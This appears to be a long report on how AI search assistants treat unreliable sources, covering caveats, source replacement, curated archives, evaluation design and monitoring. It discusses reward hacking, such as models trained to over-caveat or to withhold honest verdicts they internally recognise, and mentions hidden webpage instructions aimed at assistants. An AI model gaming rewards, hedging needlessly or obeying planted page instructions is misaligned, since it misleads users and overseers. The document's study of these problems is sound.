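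When a user is studying the source itself, no other source can fully replace it. A student who asks how Russian state media described a battle needs to see what they published, and she is unlikely to mistake it for neutral reporting. The assistant should therefore show her the source, say who controls it, and rely on other sources for its own account of the battle.

If no better source exists, the assistant should show the one it has only if that is better than showing none. Suppose a partisan site has the only report of a village council meeting, with a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2. With a caveat, the report is worth about 1.6, so the assistant should show it. If the only page that gives a dose for a new supplement belongs to the seller, the benefit might still be 3 but the harm 10. That page is worth −4.2 even with a caveat, so the assistant should leave it out and tell the user that it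 found no reliable source. Otherwise, she might assume that it hadn't looked.

### A test of web search against a trusted archive

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* shows what an assistant gains and loses when it can use only trusted sources. The researchers evaluated Evrópuvefurinn, which the University of Iceland runs with government funding to answer questions about the EU. They were preparing it for Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the EU.

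A language model wrote 287 questions covering the public debate, and Google's Gemini answered each one twice. In one mode, Gemini drew on an archive of about 670 articles experts wrote between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

Five social-science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They scored each answer on seven criteria and flagged any source they considered unfit.

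| Result | Web search | Archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 35% (65 of 187) | 6% (16 of 262) |
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer publishable after minor edits, if it answered the question | 72% | 87% |

The difference in flagged sources between the web and the archive isn't a fair measure of trustworthiness. Reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag archive articles only as outdated, because editors had already approved them. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Most flags also came from a single reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers.

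The archive's weakness was coverage. Of the 179 questions that reviewers assessed in both modes, Gemini answered 82 only with web search and 8 only with the archive. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the material was insufficient, which is much better for a public service than a confident guess.

Web search would still have answered more questions than the archive if the service had discarded every answer with a flagged source. About 60% of the reviewed web answers addressed the question and had no flagged source, compared with 48.5% for the archive. This suggests that checking pages from the open web can be more useful than switching to a small archive. But the archive was 13 years out of date, so a current one would have done better.

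The reviewers' comments also support replacing bad sources. Of the 77 comments on web sources, 17 objected to a partisan outlet, 16 objected to an opinion piece, and another 15 asked for an original or better source than the one Gemini had cited. One reviewer pointed out that Evrópuvefurinn itself had a better article on the conditions for adopting the euro, and citing that article would have been better than adding a caveat to the weaker page.

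A reviewer also recognised that a bad source is sometimes the right one to show. The reviewer had flagged a source in an answer about facts, but called it very appropriate in another answer about what people were saying in the debate.

### Why a list of trusted sites had little effect

Gemini's instructions for web search included a long list of trusted sites. To measure the list's effect, the researchers had Gemini answer the 287 questions again with and without it. Listed sites received 12% of citations without the list and 21% with it, so about four in five citations were still to unlisted sites.

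The list itself may be part of the reason. It covered EU institutions and foreign governments well but had few Icelandic news outlets, although many of the questions were about Iceland's own debate. It didn't include RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The instructions also allowed other reputable sources when the listed ones didn't cover something, so a citation outside the list could still be good. The 21% therefore measures how closely Gemini followed the list, not how trustworthy its sources were.

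A developer could enforce such a list by removing all other sites from the search results. Gemini cited about 4.3 sources per answer when the list was in its instructions, but only 0.9 of them were on the list. Unless a restricted search found more listed pages, many answers would have had no source.

### Filtering pages, training models

Selecting sources during the search has an advantage over instructing the model, because a model can't cite a page it never receives. But filtering by website is crude. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, received eight flags, and every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public. A website filter would have had to either block the newsroom's good journalism along with those pieces or let both through.

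The Icelandic researchers suggest having a second model check each page against written criteria before the assistant uses it. This would raise the cost of answering every question. The check might work well for visible features, since even GPT-4o mini could tell official pages from blogs in Seo and colleagues' audit. It would be less reliable for a partisan site that looks like a local newspaper.

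Small technical changes can also affect which sources an assistant cites more than instructions do. The version of the service that reviewers assessed never cited RÚV in 287 web answers. In the experiment with the trusted list, the same model answered the same questions with nearly the same instructions, and it cited RÚV 50 times both with and without the list. The main known differences were that the experiment collected citations in a fixed format and that the two ran a few days apart. A developer who gets good sources in a trial can't assume that users will get them too.

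Training can change how often a model gives caveats. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Such training might also remove some useful warnings, though ChatGPT still gave most of the warnings in Podqi's shopping test six months later.

Training a model to follow a simple rule, such as "always warn about supplement sellers", has a different risk. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, worry that narrow rules can change a model's behaviour more broadly. For example, they fear that a model taught to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the user, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. A model that has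 to caveat every commercial site might likewise learn to hedge everywhere.

A search filter can remove known fake shops, which have almost no legitimate use in an answer. Whether to show a propaganda site depends on the question, so the model needs to read the question before deciding. Instructions and training can help it decide, but only if the search has also found a better source.

### Assistants that use only approved sources

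Some products go further and limit the assistant to sources a company has approved. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched NewsGuard AI, a news chatbot that answers only from the 12,000 sources the company rates as reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. The chatbot also checks its answers against a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims that NewsGuard's journalists have debunked.

This removes most of the need for caveats about known bad outlets. But under NewsGuard's scoring, a site that hides its owner and its advertising can still pass the cut-off. Reliable outlets also make mistakes, and a model can misrepresent an accurate article.

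NewsGuard's announcement doesn't include figures for how often NewsGuard AI is wrong or can't answer. The 12,000 publishers NewsGuard AI draws on should cover current events far better than Iceland's old archive did, but they could still lack information about a small town or a rare disease. NewsGuard now competes with the assistants it audits, which gives it another reason to emphasise their mistakes.

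OpenAI offers something similar for medicine. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that on 24 November 2026 the company introduced healthcare versions of its models for developers, and that some of these models can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. Medicine is a promising field for this approach because bad advice can do serious harm and there is much published evidence to search.

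### What developers and broadcasters have written about sources

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles favour giving users information and avoiding needless warnings. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy where this is safe and feasible, and says that people should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". If a user asks for a site with dangerous medical advice, giving her the site respects her autonomy, and an accurate warning gives her the safety information.

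The Model Spec also gives the text of web pages no authority over the assistant by default. If a supplement seller hides an instruction on its site telling assistants to recommend it, the assistant should ignore the instruction. This rule protects against manipulation but doesn't settle whether the site's claims are true. OpenAI updated the spec again in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

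Askell and Carlsmith say Anthropic might give Claude more specific guidance on search results of "differing levels of reliability." They don't want Claude to add unnecessary caveats or be condescending about what users can handle. But they also object to Claude watering down an answer without telling the user why. By that standard, Claude shouldn't silently replace a source the user asked for with one it prefers.

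Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but Anthropic doesn't let them use it to withhold information in ways that damage users' interests. By default, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. A shop could therefore limit Claude to discussing the shop's own products, but it shouldn't have Claude hide a safety problem with one of them.

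The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, have published guidance on how assistants should answer questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) draws on a study in which 22 broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers. It calls for assistants to disclose the affiliation or partisanship of their sources. In one of its examples, Gemini answered a question about how long Vladimir Putin has been president by citing two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy, and left out that constitutional changes had allowed him to stay in office.

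The problem Yezza and colleagues describe with partisan sources is a lack of transparency or context, which a good caveat can fix. A caveat isn't enough for satire, because satire isn't evidence of what happened. For example, Perplexity cited the Dutch satirical site De Speld in an answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, without mentioning that the site was satirical. A caveat would have made the answer more honest, but the assistant should have replaced the source.

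Yezza and colleagues also list sources with a record of unreliable content or weak editorial control, though they call this "inherently a question of judgement". Their examples include a Reddit discussion that ChatGPT used to explain voting in East Germany. They also count refusing to answer a legitimate question as a failure, so an assistant can't meet their standard just by declining every topic with poor sources.

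### The case against leaving sources out

One objection to leaving out unreliable sources is that adults have a right to read them, and an assistant that quietly removes them makes that choice for its users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly argues that AI should let people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions".

An assistant has to leave out nearly every source on a topic. If it names three websites about turmeric, it omits thousands of others. A user who wants one of those, such as a natural-health site, can still ask for it, so leaving a source out by default restricts her much less than refusing to show it when she asks.

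The objection is stronger when she doesn't know what is missing. An assistant can tell her in one sentence, such as "I left out sites that sell supplements," and she can then ask for them. The Icelandic researchers suggest another option, which is to let users choose beforehand which websites or kinds of source the assistant may use. Few mainstream assistants offer this.

A second objection is that whoever decides which sources are reliable can favour one political side. People already dispute ratings of news outlets on these grounds. The Icelandic study shows how this could happen without any intention to censor. Only two of the news outlets Gemini cited had nationalist-leaning audiences, and reviewers flagged both. Blocking every flagged outlet before a vote on EU talks would have removed them both. The researchers acknowledge that their reviewers, who specialise in EU affairs, might seem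 pro-EU.

The list of trusted sites had a similar problem. It classed the European Movement's Irish site as a reputable news outlet, but one reviewer rejected an article from the European Movement because it wasn't neutral.

Leaving the choice to an open web search isn't neutral either. In the version that reviewers assessed, Gemini's citations leaned towards outlets with right-leaning audiences and never included RÚV. The lean disappeared in the experiment with the trusted list, whether or not Gemini had the list. But users of the first version got a slanted selection that nobody had chosen or could justify. A written standard can at least be public, and people can challenge it.

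Judging pages instead of whole outlets would also make the assistant less likely to exclude a political viewpoint. Reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster that openly opposes the EU, so blocking the broadcaster would also have removed the 73% they didn't flag. The assistant could keep those pages and cite the broadcaster's opinion pieces as evidence of what opponents of the EU believe.

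The third objection is that approved lists shut out small and new outlets. This is less of a problem with NewsGuard AI, because its approved sources include local news start-ups, opinion sites and single-author newsletters. But an outlet has to get a rating first, so a local paper that opened last month may be left out however good it is.

Assistants can't trust unknown sites by default, though. The Icelandic researchers cite a case in which a journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page, and mainstream assistants repeated it as fact within a day. An assistant may be unable to tell an honest reporter's new page from a fraudster's.

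The assistant can treat an unknown source differently from one with a bad record, depending on how it plans to use the source. A local paper founded a month ago is probably good enough for the time of a council meeting, and a mistake would do the user little harm. If the same paper accuses the mayor of taking bribes, the assistant should look for court records or reporting from a second newsroom. If it finds neither, it can say that the accusation comes from one new outlet and that it couldn't find confirmation.

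## How should a source policy be tested?

A source policy is a developer's set of rules for when an assistant leaves a source out, replaces it or adds a caveat. The developer should test the policy on the model, then on users, and again after release, because an assistant may write accurate caveats that users ignore, or stop writing them after an update.

### Building the questions

The audits of election answers and online shops gave an assistant no credit for leaving out a partisan site or a fake shop. Testers can fix this by testing each question in two ways. In one, the assistant searches the live web, which shows what users get. In the other, the testers supply the search results, such as ten pages of which two are unreliable. Because they know which unreliable pages the assistant received, they can count leaving one out as a success.

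The live version of the test could borrow two practices from Vykopal and colleagues. They entered their questions on the assistants' public websites rather than through the API, because the public version may filter sources more strictly. They also had a model reword each claim so that a search was less likely to return the fact-check it came from.

Testers need to rate new and obscure sites by hand. Suppose an assistant cites 100 sites, of which 60 have a published rating and 40 don't. One of the rated sites and eight of the unrated ones are unreliable. A test that drops unrated sites, as Vykopal and colleagues' did, would report that 1.7% are unreliable when the true figure is 9%. Pages that a program can't download cause a similar gap. Seo and colleagues retrieved only 58.3% of the web addresses assistants cited, and most failures were on forums and question-and-answer sites. Testers should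 open a sample of the missing pages themselves.

Testers can check for political bias by pairing sites that have the same fault but opposite politics, such as two partisan sites posing as local newspapers. Supplying one page from each side also avoids the problem in NewsGuard's election audit, where one side had published more.

Each question should also come in a neutral and a credulous form, such as "Does turmeric rebuild cartilage?" and "Why does turmeric rebuild cartilage?" Many of the questions should involve only reliable sources, because false alarms can occur only there.

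### What to measure in the answers

| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Unreliable recommendations | Share of answers that tell the user to consult or use an unreliable source |
| Coverage | Share of the unreliable sources shown that get a caveat |
| False alarms | Share of the reliable sources shown that get a caveat |
| Correct reasons | Share of caveats that name a real and relevant fault |
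| Consistency | Chance that two answers showing the same source treat it the same way |

Coverage alone can mislead. Suppose testers supply 100 unreliable pages to each of two assistants. The first shows all 100 and puts caveats on 60, so its coverage is 60% and 40 unreliable pages reach users without a caveat. The second leaves out 80 and puts caveats on 5 of the remaining 20, so its coverage is 25%, but only 15 unreliable pages reach users without a caveat. The number of unreliable pages shown without a caveat per 100 supplied is therefore the better figure for comparing assistants.

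Consistency is easy to calculate from repeated runs. If an assistant gives a caveat on a site with probability c, two answers agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². That is 82% when c is 0.9 and 50%, the minimum, when c is 0.5.

Testers have to repeat every question, because the sources an assistant cites change from run to run. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) put 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to three AI search services on nine consecutive days. He compared pairs of answers to the same query by dividing the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in at least one. The median was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. In a separate test on running gear, the citations still changed when he repeated the queries every ten minutes, too short a time for the web to have changed much.

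Sielinski works for a company that measures how visible websites are to AI, but his point applies to any audit. An auditor can't tell from a single run whether a caveat disappeared or the site it belonged to wasn't cited that time. Even with 100 answers that show unreliable sources, a measured coverage of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

### How rewarding caveats leads to caveats on everything

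Developers may also want to train models on these measures. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highest-reward ones more likely. If the reward counts only caveats, a model gets the most reward by putting one on every source.

Paying only for caveats on unreliable sources doesn't solve the problem if false alarms are free. Suppose a correct caveat earns R, a false alarm costs C, and silence earns nothing. If a site has a chance q of being unreliable, a caveat pays on average when qR is greater than (1 − q)C, or:

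q > C / (R + C)

If a test has no penalty for false alarms, adding a caveat raises the expected score for any site that has any chance of being unreliable. If a false alarm loses a quarter of the points that a correct caveat gains, adding a caveat raises the expected score only when the chance that the site is unreliable is above 20%. If a false alarm loses as many points as a correct caveat gains, that threshold rises to 50%.

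Training can produce false alarms even when it never rewards them. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether Python programs were correct. A model received a fixed reward for answering "correct". It received a larger reward for answering "buggy", but only if it also gave an input that made the program fail. A correct program has no such input, so calling it buggy earned no reward.

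The outcome depended on the size of the larger reward, after adjusting for how often the model's failing inputs worked before training. When answering "buggy" on a buggy program earned twice the reward of answering "correct", the two models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 training steps, about as many as before. When it earned three times the reward, they called 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. In another run, one of the models was trained only on buggy programs, and the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 0%.

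Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that training a model to call one program buggy makes it more likely to call others buggy. Caveats could spread from unreliable sites to reliable ones in the same way, so the training questions should include plenty of reliable sources, and the reward for a caveat shouldn't be too large. Each of these results comes from a single run on a small model, so the exact ratios won't carry over.

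Too small a reward is also a mistake. When the average reward for answering "buggy" was slightly lower than for "correct", the models ended up identifying at most 3% of the buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov studied models that had stopped giving the honest verdict in a related task with logic puzzles. A simple classifier could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle using the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A developer could use the same method to find out whether an assistant recognises that a source is bad but doesn't say so, which outside auditors can't see.

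Checklists can encourage caveats in a less obvious way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 checklist items of the kind developers use to reward answers. About 90% of the weight went to items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to items that check whether the answer is true or avoids what it shouldn't include.

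They then trained a model on medical questions with such checklists. AI judges that used the checklists preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that boilerplate disclaimers are one way to raise a score without improving the answer, though they didn't test disclaimers separately.

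In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the answers' score for coverage rose by five points during training. Their score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, fell by 28 points. One answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters. Developers should therefore keep some questions and some criteria, including a count of caveats per answer, out of training.

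### An experiment with six kinds of answer

Model tests can't show whether caveats protect anyone. For that, researchers need to assign people at random to different versions of an answer. In the turmeric example, the experiment would have six groups, or arms:

| Arm | What the answer does |
| --- | --- |
| Silent citation | Cites the natural-health site for the claim that turmeric rebuilds cartilage |
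| Vague caveat | Adds "This site may have a particular perspective" |
| Specific caveat | Adds "This site sells turmeric capsules and overstates the evidence for them" |
| Specific caveat and better source | Adds the specific caveat and a link to a hospital guide |
| Replacement | Uses the hospital guide, without the site or its claim |
| Omission | Drops the site and its claim and puts nothing in their place |

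Every answer would also cite the arthritis charity and a second unreliable site that never gets a caveat. Without that second site, the experiment couldn't detect the implied truth effect. Each person should stay in the same arm throughout, because a caveat in one answer may change how they read the next.

The researchers would record which links people open, then ask how strongly they believe several claims. One is the false claim about cartilage, which appears in the answer itself in four of the arms. A second false claim should appear only on the natural-health site, to measure the effect of opening the link. A third should come from the unmarked bad site. The researchers should also ask about true claims from the charity and the natural-health site, to calculate discernment and to see whether the caveat makes people doubt the natural-health site's true claims too. Participants would also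 rate their trust in both unmarked sources.

A week later, the researchers would ask about the same claims again without showing the answers. Some people will spend that week believing something false, so the claims should be ones that do little harm, which rules out drug doses. The researchers should correct any false beliefs after the follow-up.

Participants should read the answers at their own pace, and the experimenters should not mention caveats to them until the end. Otherwise the experiment would miss the users who would normally overlook a caveat.

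The omission arm provides a baseline that most experiments on warnings lack. Some people already believe that turmeric rebuilds cartilage, and the assistant isn't responsible for that belief. Suppose 30% believe the claim after a silent citation, 24% after a specific caveat and 18% in the omission arm. The silent citation added 12 points of false belief, and the caveat removed six of them, or half, although it cut total belief by only a fifth. If harm rises and falls with belief, that half is an estimate of r, the share of a source's harm that a caveat removes.

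### How many people the experiment needs

To compare two arms on a yes-or-no outcome, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the researchers expect. The number 7.85 comes from two common choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), and a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none.

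For a fall in belief from 30% to 24%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.1824 = 0.3924. Dividing by 0.06² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 855 people per arm. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Question | Rates compared | People per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the specific caveat lower belief? | 30% and 24% | 855 |
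| Do people open the bad link less often? | 25% and 20% | 1,090 |
| Does replacement beat the specific caveat? | 24% and 20% | 1,680 |
| Does discernment improve? | 30 and 36 points | 1,900 |
| Does half the effect remain after a week? | 30% and 27% | 3,550 |
| Does belief in the unmarked bad site rise? | 30% and 33% | 3,760 |

(The discernment figure assumes that each person judges one true and one false claim, that 60% believe the true one in both arms, and that the two answers are unrelated.)

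An experiment with 855 people per arm could therefore show that caveats work but fail to detect the spillover that cancels part of the benefit. Only the silent and specific-caveat arms need the larger sample. If a fifth of participants drop out before the follow-up, the researchers should recruit about 4,440 people for each of those two arms. With 1,680 in each of the other four, the total is about 15,600, roughly three times the size of either Li and Aral's experiment on links or Warren and colleagues' experiment on expressed confidence.

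Estimating r takes even more people, because it is a ratio of two uncertain differences. With 855 people per arm and the rates above, an estimate of 50% would have a margin of error from about 21% to 79%. That range is too wide to choose between a caveat and a replacement in the earlier turmeric example, where the answer depended on whether r was above 40%. Even with 3,760 per arm, the range would be 36% to 64%, which still includes 40%.

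Asking each person several questions makes the estimate of r more precise. If each person answers six questions, and any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.3, each person provides as much information as 2.4 people answering one question each. With 3,760 people per arm, the range for r would then narrow to about 41% to 59%. Asking several questions also guards against a result that holds only for turmeric, provided the questions involve different sources with different faults.

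### Can simulated users replace people?

Users simulated by a language model can help developers design the experiment, but there is good evidence that they can't replace it. Developers may be tempted to rely on them anyway because an experiment with 15,600 people is expensive.

Simulated users work best for ranking assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses 909 conversations in which assistants tutored people in maths or helped them write documents. When the researchers gave simulated users profiles of real people's backgrounds and message styles, the simulated users' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the simulated users unreliable.

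Wang and Hu (2026) come much closer to testing caveats than either of those studies, because they examine expressions of doubt. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, they used simulated users to try to reproduce an experiment called Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. On college maths questions, people relied on the AI 90.1% of the time when its wording was confident and 14.6% when it was doubtful. One simulated user relied on it 94.8% and 83.3% of the time, and another 5.2% and 0%. A developer who trusted either simulated user would conclude that expressing doubt has little effect on reliance.

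The most accurate model Wang and Hu tried, using a different prompt, still missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. It missed the differences between subjects, such as maths and law, by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points.

Models that predict people's answers well can still misjudge how a message changes those answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models predict how 59,508 people in 62 countries would respond to 11 messages about climate change. The models matched individual answers about as well as simple statistical formulas fitted to human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on average. This is about twice the formulas' error and more than the six-point fall that the caveat experiment is meant to detect.

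The errors were largest for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs, so simulated clicks are especially suspect. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers often increased the errors. For one model, it raised the error on actions from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

Simulated people are also more consistent than real ones. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared simulated people with 1,571 survey participants in the United States and South Korea. The simulations overstated how closely willingness to share a false claim follows belief in it. An experiment on simulated users could therefore overestimate how much a caveat reduces sharing by reducing belief.

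*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Cui and colleagues compared models' results with those of 156 earlier experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. This is a serious flaw for testing caveats, because developers especially need to know when a caveat has no effect.

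Most of these studies used small or fairly old models, and newer models may do better. A developer would still have to show that they do by comparing their results with those of experiments on people, ideally experiments that tested caveats.

Hullman and colleagues recommend simulation for exploring ideas and choosing between designs. A simulated pilot might reveal a confusing question or help narrow forty possible caveats to four for testing. They also describe statistical calibration, a way to save money in the main experiment. Researchers run the experiment on fewer people, have a model predict those people's answers, and use the model's errors to correct its predictions for a larger simulated group. The resulting estimate is unbiased if certain assumptions hold, but the method saves little when the predictions are poor.

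### What AI graders can check

AI is more reliable at grading text than at predicting people's behaviour. AI graders can search thousands of answers for caveats and sort the cited pages by type, as Seo and colleagues' grader did. But some graders are more accurate than others. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several with a panel of three stronger models. On science questions, GPT-4o mini wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its judgements, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.

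In one set of training runs, about a third of the wrongly given credits went to answers that met only one of an item's two requirements. If a grader is asked "Does the answer warn about the site and say that it sells supplements?", it may well accept any warning. Testers should ask separately whether the answer includes a caveat and whether the reason it gives is right. A person should also check at least a sample of the reasons against the site, since the grader may make the same mistake as the assistant about who owns it.

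Graders can also be biased against caveats. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the AI judges it tested marked answers down for expressing doubt, even when the answers were just as correct. Current graders may have improved, but a developer should test a grader for this bias before using it to score overall quality.

Grading participants' own words is even riskier. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight AI models regraded essays from an experiment on teaching writing. All eight sets of grades showed that the teaching had helped, but the size of the effect varied widely. The model whose grades best matched those of human graders overall wasn't notably better at estimating that effect.

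The same thing could happen when participants explain in writing what is wrong with the natural-health site. Suppose 60% of participants in each of two arms understand the problem, but the grader misses 10% of the good explanations in one arm and 20% in the other. The scores would be 54% and 48%, a six-point difference even though understanding is the same in both arms. Human graders who don't know which arm an answer came from should therefore check a sample from every arm.

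### What happened to Google's warning banners

Warnings can vanish after release without announcement. From 2022, Google placed a banner above some search results warning that the results might not include reliable information on the topic. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, looked for these banners by running 1.4 million queries that people had shared as links on social media. They ran the full set in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

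The banner appeared on 0.021% of the queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. Search results hadn't improved enough to explain the decline. Among queries that had a banner in both of the first two rounds, the average quality score of the websites fell from 0.627 out of 1 in the second round to 0.619 in the third. Robertson and colleagues conclude that Google may have dropped the banner around August 2024, shortly before the US elections.

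Even while Google used the banner, it rarely appeared on low-quality results. About 0.83% of queries in the first round led to results with an average quality score of 0.5 or less, and only 0.45% of those results pages had a banner. The researchers used a model trained to recognise pages like those with banners, and found 29 to 58 times more such pages than Google had marked.

The banners were also unstable. Of the 301 queries that had one in October 2023, 154 had lost it by March. In June 2024, the researchers repeated the 301 queries about every four hours for two and a half weeks. On average, 3.2% of the queries with a banner had lost it by the next search. The researchers couldn't find a simple rule that explained all the changes.

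No banner ever appeared when a query used a special command, such as "site:naturalnews.com", which restricts results to one website. Someone could share a link to search results that came only from a notorious site, with no warning at the top. Google has said that it respects users' choice to seek out low-quality content, but a person who follows someone else's link hasn't necessarily made that choice.

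These queries don't represent what people normally search for, so the percentages are a poor measure of an average user's experience. They are more useful for showing how a warning system can fail.

### Monitoring caveats after release

The Google audit suggests that a developer should rerun a fixed set of questions every week and whenever the model, the search system or the instructions change. Each question needs several runs, or ordinary variation will look like a change in policy. To detect a fall in coverage from 50% to 40%, a developer needs about 385 answers from before the change and as many from after it, counting only answers that show an unreliable source.

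A random sample of users' questions is a poor way to find rare warnings. At the rate Google showed banners in the first round, 10,000 queries would produce about two. Developers should check a set of questions chosen because they often lead to bad sources, along with a random sample of real conversations to estimate how common the problem is.

The fixed set should include requests that ask for an unreliable site by name. Google's system never showed a warning in the equivalent case, though this is where an assistant's caveat can help most.

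Developers should also record caveats and source quality separately. If both caveats and bad sources become rarer, the assistant may have started choosing better sources. If only the caveats become rarer, as happened with Google's banners, users have lost a warning without getting better sources. Outsiders needed 1.4 million queries to discover this, and even then they couldn't be sure what Google had done, which a public log of policy changes would have shown.

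Developers can also run larger experiments with real users than a laboratory can. A developer could show two wordings of a caveat to randomly chosen users and compare how often they open the link. If clicks are as rare as the 1% that Pew recorded for links in Google's AI summaries, detecting a fall to 0.5% would take about 4,670 answers per wording, which a popular assistant would collect quickly. Clicks don't measure belief, so this test can't replace the experiment with six arms.

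### Results that should change the policy

A developer should decide what would count as failure before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad one.

| Result | What to change |
| --- | --- |
| A vague caveat does no better than silence | Stop using vague caveats |
| Replacement leaves fewer false beliefs than a specific caveat and is as useful | Replace the source by default |
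| The caveat's effect is gone after a week | Stop repeating the source's false claims in the answer, even with a caveat |
| False alarms rise with coverage in training | Add reliable sources to the training questions and penalise false alarms |
| Matched left-wing and right-wing sites get caveats at different rates | Correct the standard before extending it to more sites |
| Coverage falls after an update while bad sources remain | Undo the update |

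If the experiment finds spillover, the developer should recalculate the break-even coverage, below which caveats increase false belief overall. If caveats lower false belief by six points for marked sources and raise it by a constant three points for unmarked ones, the break-even coverage is one-third. A developer whose assistant has lower coverage should remove more of the bad sources before adding caveats to the rest.

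Results may also be inconclusive. With 855 people per arm, a two-point fall in belief has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the caveat might do nothing or might work as well as hoped. Until a larger experiment shows which is true, replacing the unreliable source is the safer default because it protects users whether or not they heed warnings.
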